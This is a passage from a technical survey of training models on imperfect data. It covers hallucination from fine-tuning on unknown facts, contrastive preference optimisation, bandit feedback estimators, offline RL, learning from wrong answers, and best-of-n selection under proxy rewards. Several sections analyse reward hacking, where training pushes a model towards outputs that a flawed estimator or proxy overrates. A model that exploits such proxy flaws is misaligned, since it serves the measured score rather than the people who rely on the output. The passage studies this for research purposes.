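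Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2 and short factual questions. Before fine-tuning the model, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size but with different proportions of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

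| The original model's answers to the training questions | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on facts it always got right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Long training on unknown facts made the model worse at using facts it already knew, and its accuracy on the easiest ones fell to 55.8%. The damage came late because the model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Removing the unknown examples from mixed training sets made almost no difference with early stopping but clearly helped after 50 passes. Across all the runs, test accuracy was 0.83 points lower for each additional tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and 0.73 points higher for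 each additional tenth made up of known facts it had learned. The best training questions were those the model sometimes got right, so keeping only the facts it knows best also gives worse results.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a training set that was half unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all questions. Per 100 questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 and wrong ones from 57 to about 22. This is an improvement when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, as in medical advice, but not when only correct answers count, as in a quiz. Classifying the facts also took a lot of computation, with more than 15 million model runs for the whole dataset.

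The study covers one model and very short answers, but later work has found similar effects elsewhere. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies of long-form writing and of ordinary instruction data in which unfamiliar claims also increased false statements. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies to control exactly what a model knew. When every fine-tuning fact of one type, such as university degrees, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half.

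How the new facts are distributed matters more than their overall share. Dang and colleagues replaced some of the known facts of one type with new ones, and either kept or removed the remaining known facts. Without the known facts, even a small number of new ones did severe damage and reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training largely reversed both effects. This takes much less work than checking the whole dataset, but it still requires some facts that the model has certainly learned.

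It is less clear whether the model is learning a general habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues favour that explanation, partly because training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set, though the effect was less than half as strong as on those that were. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) presents evidence that the main cause is interference between similar facts. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the city's name with a meaningless code, they found no such effect, even with many new facts. A general habit of guessing should have developed in both cases, so this is strong evidence that interference is at least the larger part of the problem.

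The two explanations suggest different remedies. The references should admit uncertainty if the problem is guessing, but if it is interference, the new facts can stay as long as training protects the old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports that the model learned new facts without forgetting old ones under self-distillation, which also trains it to match its own earlier predictions. Freezing some of the parameters also protected the old facts, but the model did not retain the new ones. *PRISM* (2026) describes two approaches from other groups: a loss that lets the model abstain from a reference that conflicts with its knowledge, and a filter that keeps only familiar instruction data.

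### Flawed human references and contrastive preference optimisation

Filtering assumes that most references are good enough to keep. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) questioned this even for FLORES-200, a carefully made set of professional translations. They compared its references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. Two learned metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation against the source text, without using a reference. The table gives the KIWI-XXL results, averaged over five languages.

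| | Reference | ALMA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, average score | 85.3 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Into English, scored above the reference | – | 73% | 79% |
| From English, average score | 87.9 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| From English, scored above the reference | – | 42% | 49% |

For translation into English, XCOMET gave smaller majorities, 60% for ALMA and 54% for GPT-4. These results don't establish that the models translate better than people. Learned metrics have faults too. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* that one such metric gave high scores to sentences unrelated to the reference. The difference between the two directions also has a simple explanation. The makers of FLORES-200 had English sentences translated into the other languages, so the English "references" are the originals, and any error or omission in the foreign version counts against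 them.

In the paper's own example, the English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where CEP is Haiti's electoral council. Xu and colleagues consider the reference flawed because it leaves the abbreviation unexplained, while both models gave the council's full name. GPT-4 wrote that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time, and ALMA wrote that the council had selected him for the fifth time. But Martelly was the president, and the sentence is about the fifth council of his presidency. The error is in the Chinese version, which GPT-4 translated faithfully, and not in the reference. The pair is still bad for training because its two sides don't mean the same thing.

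Xu and colleagues responded with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which trains on both a good and a less good translation. For each source they took the reference, the GPT-4 translation and the ALMA translation, and averaged the two metrics' scores. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred output, $y_w$, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, $y_l$. The reference came first only 17% to 27% of the time, depending on the language. The loss for each source is

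$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is 0.1. The second term is ordinary likelihood training on the preferred output. The first term raises the preferred output and lowers the rejected one, and its weight is largest when the model has them in the wrong order. Take Model 2, which gives the good paraphrase B a probability of 0.05 and the reversed meaning C a probability of 0.50. If B is preferred and C rejected, the first term adds 0.056 to the likelihood weight of 1 on B and puts a weight of −0.056 on C. DPO has a similar first term, but it measures both probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, which CPO doesn't need to keep in memory.

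The researchers trained ALMA on about 22,000 such pairs. For translation from English, its average KIWI-XXL score rose from 82.7 to 85.7. Likelihood training on the preferred outputs alone gave 82.4, and DPO gave 82.1. The gain therefore depended on combining better references with rejected outputs. The quality of the rejected outputs mattered too. When the researchers made them by randomly deleting and swapping words in good translations, the score reached only 83.1, because a model learns little from avoiding mistakes it would never make.

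Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training pairs and evaluate the results, so part of the gain could be higher scores without better translations. They argue against this by noting that likelihood training and DPO didn't raise the scores, but the argument is weak because a more effective optimiser may exploit a flaw that the others don't. Their human evaluation is better evidence. Bilingual raters gave 400 Chinese–English translations from each model a score out of 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. That is a real improvement, but the test covered one language direction, with one rater for each pair of translations.

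The training set's dependence on its scorer is easier to see when the score is narrower. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) aimed to reduce hallucinations and omissions by ranking translations by how many source words an automatic aligner could match to words in the translation. Many human translations became the rejected output. A translator may leave out a redundant word for good reason, but the aligner counts it as missing. Training with DPO on these pairs reduced hallucinations and omissions, but overall quality was mixed, with slightly higher BLEU and lower scores on the learned metric COMET. The aligner also gave high scores to translations that copied the source, since every word has an obvious match, so the researchers had to add a separate filter to keep them from becoming the preferred outputs.

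## Learning from few references and few ratings

A translation model might choose from 30,000<sup>100</sup> outputs, but the training data usually contain only one of them for each input, and may contain none where translators are scarce or expensive. User ratings of a deployed system are a cheaper source of information, because many people see its outputs and some of them leave a rating. But users rate only the output they see, so a very low rating shows that this output is bad but not which others would have been good.

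### Reweighting a log of ratings

Each entry in a log of such ratings contains an input $x$, the output $y$ that the system showed, and a rating $\delta$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler learns only what the chosen lever pays. Developers prefer to train on a log instead of updating a live system, so that they can test the new model before anyone uses it. Kreutzer and colleagues also warn that some feedback is adversarial or misleading, and a live system would learn from it immediately.

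The average rating in the log measures the logging policy, $\mu$, and not the new model, $\pi_\theta$. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by weighting each rating by the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

The denominator, called the propensity, is the probability that the logging policy produced the output. Suppose that Model 2 is the deployed system and samples its translations of the German sentence at random, and that users' ratings equal the true rewards.

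| Candidate | Share of the log (Model 2) | Probability under Model 1 | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.400 |
| B. Good paraphrase | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| C. Reversed meaning | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| D. "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average rating in the log is 0.50, which is Model 2's expected reward. The contributions add up to 0.88, which is Model 1's expected reward, even though nobody has run Model 1.

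This correction makes the estimate noisy. B supplies more than half of the total but makes up only 5% of the log. A log of 20 entries has a 36% chance of not including B at all, in which case the estimate is about 0.43. If B appears twice, the estimate is about 1.3, which is higher than any possible reward. Long outputs make the noise worse, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times its old probability, the output's weight is nearly 14,000.

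### When the system always shows its top output

The correction also requires that the logging policy sometimes produces the outputs that the new model would produce. Commercial translation systems rarely vary their outputs to allow this, because some users would then see a translation that is probably worse. They always show the most probable output, so it has a propensity of 1 and every other output has a propensity of 0.

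If Model 2 worked like this, everyone who entered the German sentence would see C, and the log would contain only C with its rating of 0.1. The estimate would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for Model 1 and 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Model 2. The model that reverses the meaning half the time would score ten times as high as the better one. Weighting can't correct this, because the log would have no entries for A and B.

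Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, cite earlier proofs that learning is impossible in general if the logging system does not explore. They tried it anyway, with the objective that remains when every propensity is 1, which they call deterministic propensity matching:

$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

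Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that this objective is highest when every logged output with a rating above zero has a probability of 1. A model trained to that point copies the whole log, including the outputs users disliked. Inverse propensity scoring has the same optimum on a finite log.

Take a log with just two entries, for two different sentences. Users rated one output 0.1 and the other 0.9, and the new model gives them probabilities $p$ and $q$. The plain objective is $(0.1p+0.9q)/2$, so training raises both probabilities, only more slowly for the bad output. There are two simple remedies. One is to subtract the average rating, 0.5, from each rating, which gives weights of −0.4 and +0.4. The other is self-normalisation, which divides by the total probability of the logged outputs:

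$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i\delta_i\,\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_i\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}=\frac{0.1p+0.9q}{p+q}$$

Raising $p$ now lowers the objective, because it takes a larger share of the total for the bad output.

| $p$ (rated 0.1) | $q$ (rated 0.9) | Plain objective | Average subtracted | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | **0.50** | 0 | 0.5 |
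| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | **0.20** | **0.9** |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.002 | **0.9** |

The last row shows a flaw in self-normalisation that Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler also prove. The objective is at its maximum whenever every output below the top rating has zero probability and at least one top-rated output has nonzero probability. A third output rated 0.85 would also need zero probability.

Both remedies also compare outputs for different inputs. If the best translation of a hard sentence has a reward of 0.4 and the average reward is 0.5, that translation gets a negative weight. Neither remedy controls which outputs gain probability when training lowers the probability of a bad one. After C loses probability, "I don't know" may gain as much as the good paraphrase.

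### Feedback on parts of an output

Self-normalisation needs the total over the whole log, which takes too much computation to recalculate at every step for a neural network. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, use a total from a slightly older copy of the model and update it a few times per pass through the data. They concede that this loses the formal justification. It also loses the useful property in the example, because the old total is constant within each step. The update is therefore the plain update multiplied by a constant, and it again raises the probability of the output rated 0.1.

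Their system turns English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. They trained it on 2,000 pairs of questions and queries, ran it on 1,000 new questions, and asked nine people to judge the resulting queries. Since few people can read the query language, a program converted each query into short statements, such as one naming the town, and the judges marked each statement right or wrong. Judging a query took 16 seconds on average. The researchers also simulated feedback on 22,765 questions by comparing each query with the correct one. The scores are F1, which combines the share of questions the system answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct.

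| Training method | Human feedback, about 1,000 questions | Simulated feedback, 22,765 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Copy the fully correct queries | 57.8 | 63.2 |
| Plain objective | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| Plain objective, delayed normalisation | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| Feedback on each token | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| Feedback on each token, delayed normalisation | 58.4 | 64.4 |

On the larger log, copying the correct queries beat both methods that used one rating per query. Only training on feedback for individual tokens did better. When that feedback is 0 or 1, this method is also a form of copying, because it applies likelihood training to the tokens that users marked correct and skips the rest. Unlike copying only the correct queries, it can learn from the correct parts of a wrong query, which is an advantage because more than half of the queries in the larger log contained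 an error.

### Estimating the missing ratings

A developer can also use the log to train a reward estimator, $\hat r(x,y)$, which predicts the rating of any output, including outputs that no user has seen. The doubly robust objective combines its predictions with the real ratings. For a deterministic log it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(\delta_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\,\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_{y}\hat r(x_i,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)\Big]$$

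The sum over $y$ is the model's expected reward according to the estimator, and in practice it covers a few samples from the model. The term before it replaces the estimator's prediction for the logged output with the user's rating. Suppose the log contains only C, rated 0.1, and the estimator predicts 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 0.88 | 0.50 |
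| Plain objective | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust objective | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The doubly robust objective ranks the models correctly because it can give credit for A and B. It is called doubly robust because, when the log includes random exploration, its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the estimator is right. With a deterministic log, its scores for outputs outside the log depend on the estimator, which is a proxy reward.

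Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these objectives on an older, phrase-based German–English system that they wanted to adapt to TED talks. They simulated each rating by comparing the logged translation with a reference. The starting system scored 22.8 BLEU.

| Method | BLEU gain, deterministic log | BLEU gain, randomly sampled log |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | +0.67 | +0.58 |
| Doubly robust | +1.41 | +2.04 |
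| Doubly robust, tuned weight on the estimator | +2.02 | +2.09 |

Tuning the system on the references themselves gained 2.82 points. The best method achieved about 70% of that gain from one rating per sentence. Random exploration made little difference to this method.

Lawrence and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction of the proofs by implicit exploration. The system always translates a given sentence the same way, but it can translate the same German word differently in different sentences, so the ratings contain some information about which translation suits which context. It surely also helped that the system ranked translations with only 12 features, so a rating on one sentence affected the ranking on all the others. A neural network has millions of parameters and can learn one sentence without changing much elsewhere.

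### How reliable ratings are

Simulated ratings are consistent, but people disagree with one another and with themselves. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured this disagreement in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen students fluent in German and English rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose the better translation from each of 400 pairs. The study used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

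| Ratings included | Five-point scale | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, adjusted for each rater's habits | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Only the less disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Kreutzer and colleagues' later overview cites the figures 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for pairwise choices as evidence that the ratings are more reliable, contrary to the common belief that comparisons are easier. But the first figure comes from the eight most consistent of the sixteen raters who used the scale, and the second from the five most consistent of the fourteen who made pairwise choices. Before any filtering, the two methods were equally unreliable, and when the researchers removed disputed translations instead of inconsistent raters, pairwise choices were slightly more reliable. The scale does have a practical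 advantage, because a developer can correct for a rater who never gives a five. It also shows whether two translations were both good or both terrible, which a choice between them does not.

The five-point ratings were also more useful for training. The researchers fitted one reward estimator to each kind of judgement and used it to adapt a neural German–English system to TED talks:

| Source of the reward | BLEU |
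|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| Logged human ratings, without an estimator | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on pairwise choices | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on five-point ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on simulated, noise-free ratings | 28.2 |
| Simulated rating for every new output | 32.5 |

Ratings of a few hundred translations were enough to train an estimator that improved the system by 1.1 points. Noise in the human ratings lowered the score by only 0.1 points compared with clean ratings of the same translations. Having so few rated translations lowered it far more, as the gap between 28.2 and 32.5 shows, although part of that gap exists because the simulated reward closely resembles the BLEU test.

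The result needs two qualifications. Each rating was an average over several people, which removes much of the noise a real log would contain. The estimator was also trained on 90,000 other translations to prevent overfitting, and their simulated scores required references from another subject area. The reported comparison doesn't include an estimator trained on the simulated scores alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the human ratings.

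Real users gave much less reliable ratings. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied 148,000 star ratings of Spanish product titles on eBay. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same titles, their scores did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with one another. A shopper's rating may reflect the photograph, the product or a late delivery, and the site gave users no instructions beyond asking them to rate the translation.

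The researchers used these logs to train a model that had never seen product titles:

| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Plain objective with self-normalisation, real ratings | 28.2 |
| The same, with the ratings shuffled at random | 28.2 |
| Copy all logged translations, ignoring ratings | 32.0 |
| Copy all, plus a reward for overlap with the logged translation | 34.5 |
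| The same, five-star translations only | 34.4 |
| The same, a random selection of equal size | 34.2 |

Training on the real ratings helped no more than training on random ones. Training the model to copy the logged translations helped a lot because they came from eBay's production system, which was better at translating product titles than the model being trained. After training with the doubly robust objective, its estimator predicted higher user ratings, but BLEU stayed the same and the translations needed about 12% more edits to correct. This was reward hacking: the estimator had learned to overrate translations with serious faults, and training pushed the model towards producing them.

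Clicks were a better signal. When a Spanish speaker searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a translated title, the title should probably contain those words. A reward for matching the search raised the share of search words that appeared in the titles to 68%, compared with 63% for copying, and left BLEU about the same. The reward still had to be combined with likelihood training on the logged titles, because on its own it would have taught the model to produce titles made up only of search words.

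### Copying and offline reinforcement learning

On eBay, copying beat every method that trained directly on the star ratings. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares copying more generally with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log of actions and rewards. The study covers robotics, navigation and Atari games. Its reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward expected to follow it, and lower the estimate for actions that are rare in the log. Because an action's value includes later rewards, a learner can combine the good start of one failed attempt with the good ending of another.

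Their bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

$$\text{copying: }\;\frac{(C-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{offline reinforcement learning: }\;\sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}}+\frac{CSH}{N}$$

where the bounded quantity is the reward lost relative to the best policy, $S$ is the number of situations, $H$ is roughly the number of steps in a task, and $N$ is the number of logged steps. $C$ measures how well the log covers the best policy's behaviour, and equals 1 when the best policy produced the log. In that case copying loses at most about $SH/N$, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. When $C$ is above 1, copying has a term that no amount of data removes, while the whole bound for offline reinforcement learning still shrinks.

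They identify two conditions that favour reinforcement learning. The first is that only a few steps are critical. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through a doorway. A model trained by copying learns to reproduce the exact route across the room, whereas one trained on rewards can learn that most routes work. The second is noisy data that include mistakes and recoveries, because an expert who never drifts off course provides no examples of how to get back on it.

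The robot experiments support both conditions. All the logs for a given task were the same size:

| Task | Copying an expert | Offline RL on expert data | Offline RL on noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp an object | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 15% | 24% | 86% |

These gains depended on careful tuning. Without it, offline reinforcement learning on the expert data did worse than copying on two of these three tasks. Even after tuning, it did worse than copying on one task with human demonstrations, opening a door (79% compared with 86%).

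None of these experiments involves text, but parts of the analysis plausibly carry over. Most words in a translation have acceptable alternatives, but a few, such as the "not" in "does not apply", are essential to the meaning. The benefit of noisy data is harder to reproduce because it requires a log that covers the situations a good policy would reach, and a log of top outputs contains only one output per sentence. A developer who wants the benefit has to sample several outputs per sentence and have a person or program score them.

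### Asking for a good outcome

Outcome-conditioned copying is another way to use a whole log. The developer labels each output with the result it achieved, such as "five stars", and trains the model to copy the output given the input and the label. In use, the model always gets the label "five stars". This method needs no reward estimator or policy gradient.

By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model of this kind gives each output a probability proportional to

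$$\mu(y\mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{outcome}\mid x,y)$$

Outcome-conditioned imitation learning starts from the logging policy and favours outputs that tended to achieve the desired outcome. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that this can make a policy worse when the log mixes attempts at different goals, even though it looks like a clear improvement.

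Suppose half of a translation system's users ask for formal Spanish and half for informal. The system currently uses the requested style 90% of the time. Readers then label each translation as formal or informal, and 70% of their labels match the style the system used. The label therefore matches the requested style with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The developer trains a new model on the pooled log with the readers' labels. Half of the translations in the log are formal, since the pool ignores what each user asked for. Among translations labelled "formal", 70% are formal in style, so the new model uses the requested style only 70% of the time. Its success rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is 12% worse than before. More data cannot help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect fit. Repeating the procedure doesn't help either, because the new pool is again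 half formal and so produces the same model.

Pooling the log does the damage because it averages away the old system's information about each request, and reweighting by outcome recovers only part of that information. To correct this, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second model on the pooled log without labels, divide the conditioned model's probabilities by the second model's, and multiply the result by the old policy's probabilities for the request. In the example, the ratios are 0.7/0.5 for the right style and 0.3/0.5 for the wrong one. The corrected model uses the right style 95% of the time and succeeds 68% of the time, close to the maximum of 70%.

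How much this matters depends on the data. On five standard control tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the mix of actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. If users care about a single outcome and the log comes only from attempts at it, the original method does improve the policy, because there are no other goals to average over. A translation log whose only goal is good translation is close to this case. But in a deterministic log, each sentence has one output and one label, so the method has almost nothing to reweight.

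### Learning from wrong answers

Most of the methods so far ignore bad outputs or give them small positive weights. Language models produce many wrong answers to mathematics problems, and an answer checker can label them reliably, so recent work tries to train on them directly. The obvious way is to weight correct solutions +1 and incorrect ones −1.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains why this fails on a fixed log. Lowering the log-probability of a wrong solution improves the objective without limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of a solution the model has already stopped producing, which eventually damages the model's other outputs. Training on fresh samples avoids this problem because a solution with almost no probability hardly ever appears among them.

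The paper's algorithm, TOPR, reduces the weight of a wrong solution as the model abandons it:

$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}}=\sum_{y:\,R(y)\ge0}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)+\sum_{y:\,R(y)<0}\mu(y)\,\min\Big\{\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big\}\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

Correct solutions get ordinary likelihood training, so the model can quickly learn even a solution that starts out unlikely. Wrong solutions get a negative weight, equal in size to the propensity ratio from inverse propensity scoring, capped at 1. If the model had a 10% chance of writing a wrong solution when it generated the data, the weight starts at −1, then changes to −0.1 when the probability falls to 1% and to −0.001 at 0.01%.

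*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* compares its algorithm, TOPR, with others on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Every method trained on the same 16 solutions per problem, which Llama 3 8B generated for about 7,500 training problems. The version with fixed weights of +1 and −1 improved at first and then collapsed into outputs with no recognisable answer. PPO soon stopped improving, because it ignores a solution once that solution's probability has moved too far. DPO did better but stayed well behind TOPR. A known weakness of DPO is that its loss depends on how likely a good output is relative to a bad one, so the loss can fall even while the good output becomes less likely. For example, the loss falls if the good output's probability drops from 10% to 5% and the bad one's drops from 10% to 0.1%.

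Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR. Adding wrong solutions helped most on problems the model could rarely solve, where it had few correct solutions to copy.

The best mix contained surprisingly few correct solutions. With rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting a baseline $c$ gives each correct solution a weight of $1-c$ and each wrong one a weight of $-(1+c)$. If a fraction $p$ of the solutions is correct, their effective share, $\tilde p$, follows from the odds:

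$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{1-c}{1+c}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Accuracy was highest when this share was between 10% and 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the solutions in the data were correct. If half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.8 lowers the effective share to 10%. The usual baseline, the average reward, always makes the share 50%, just as it gave the two logged translations equal and opposite weights. That is well above the best range, so a baseline that works for fresh samples can be a poor choice for a fixed log.

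In a later experiment with several rounds of sampling and training, the researchers kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for a random selection. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, a harder set of problems, where correct solutions were so rare that discarding any of them was harmful.

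These experiments had many outputs for each input and a checker that rarely made mistakes. A log of user ratings has neither. eBay's users rated the Spanish title of a bush bean listing one star on average, while the experts rated it 4.7. A method that learns from negative examples would have trained the model to avoid that title.

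## Choosing training outputs with an approximate score

An answer checker or a reward model can score any number of outputs, so developers can use one to build a training set without human references or user ratings. They usually sample several outputs for each prompt, keep either the one with the highest proxy reward (best-of-n) or all that pass a test, and fine-tune on those. They may then use reinforcement learning on the same proxy.

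*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers use best-of-n widely in post-training. SFT on filtered outputs raises a lower bound on the filter's score, so the model moves towards whatever the proxy favours. Errors in the proxy matter more here than in ordinary evaluation, because selection picks out high-scoring outputs, including some that score highly only by error.

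### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose that the true rewards of a model's outputs for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution:

$$U=V+E$$

where $V$ is the true reward, $E$ the error and $U$ the proxy score. The variance of $U$ is 2, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winner of best-of-16 has an average proxy score of $\sqrt2\times1.77\approx2.5$.

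Its expected true reward is only half of that. $V$ and $E$ have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so if we know only their sum $u$, the expected value of each is $u/2$. The winner is therefore 1.25 units better than an average output, on average, and the other 1.25 units are luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

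| Candidates per prompt | Apparent gain | Real gain | Gain if the true reward chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With normal errors of any size, the real share of the apparent gain is $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E))$. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, a quarter of the gain is real. A developer can detect the exaggeration by rescoring the winners with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first one's. In the best-of-16 example, the winners would average 1.25 on the second proxy.

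Errors of this kind make a training set look better than it is, but selection still helps, since the real gain keeps growing with the number of candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

### When more selection does harm

More selection starts to do harm when the very highest scores go to poor outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

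| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is a mixture of true quality (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%) that is strongest in the poor output. On ordinary samples the proxy seems sound, because it ranks the good output above the fair one and those two make up 98% of what the model writes. But best-of-n returns the poor output whenever it is among the candidates, which happens with probability $1-0.98^n$. Working this through for several values of $n$ gives:

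| Candidates | Poor output wins | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 128 | 92% | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The true reward is highest when the output is selected from four candidates. With 128 candidates, the true reward is far below that of an unselected output, even though the proxy reward is at its highest. A model that perfectly fits the outputs selected from 128 candidates would write the poor output 92% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model.

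Random errors can also do harm if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose an output scores 10 units above average. If the errors are normal, as in the first example, quality and error most likely contributed about 5 units each, because two large deviations are far more probable than one enormous one. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is more likely, so the score provides almost no information about quality.

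Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out where best-of-n ends up as the number of candidates grows, for true rewards that have a maximum and a minimum:

| Errors in the proxy | True reward of the winner as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises to the maximum |
| Laplace (tails that shrink exponentially) | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed | Ends at the average of an unselected output |
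| Normal, but largest for bad outputs | Can end below that average |

The last row may be the most relevant, since a reward model could easily be less reliable on strange or bad outputs. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, the proxy ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time, yet the winners still got worse as the number of candidates grew. Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is an average over all outputs, but with 64 candidates the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time.

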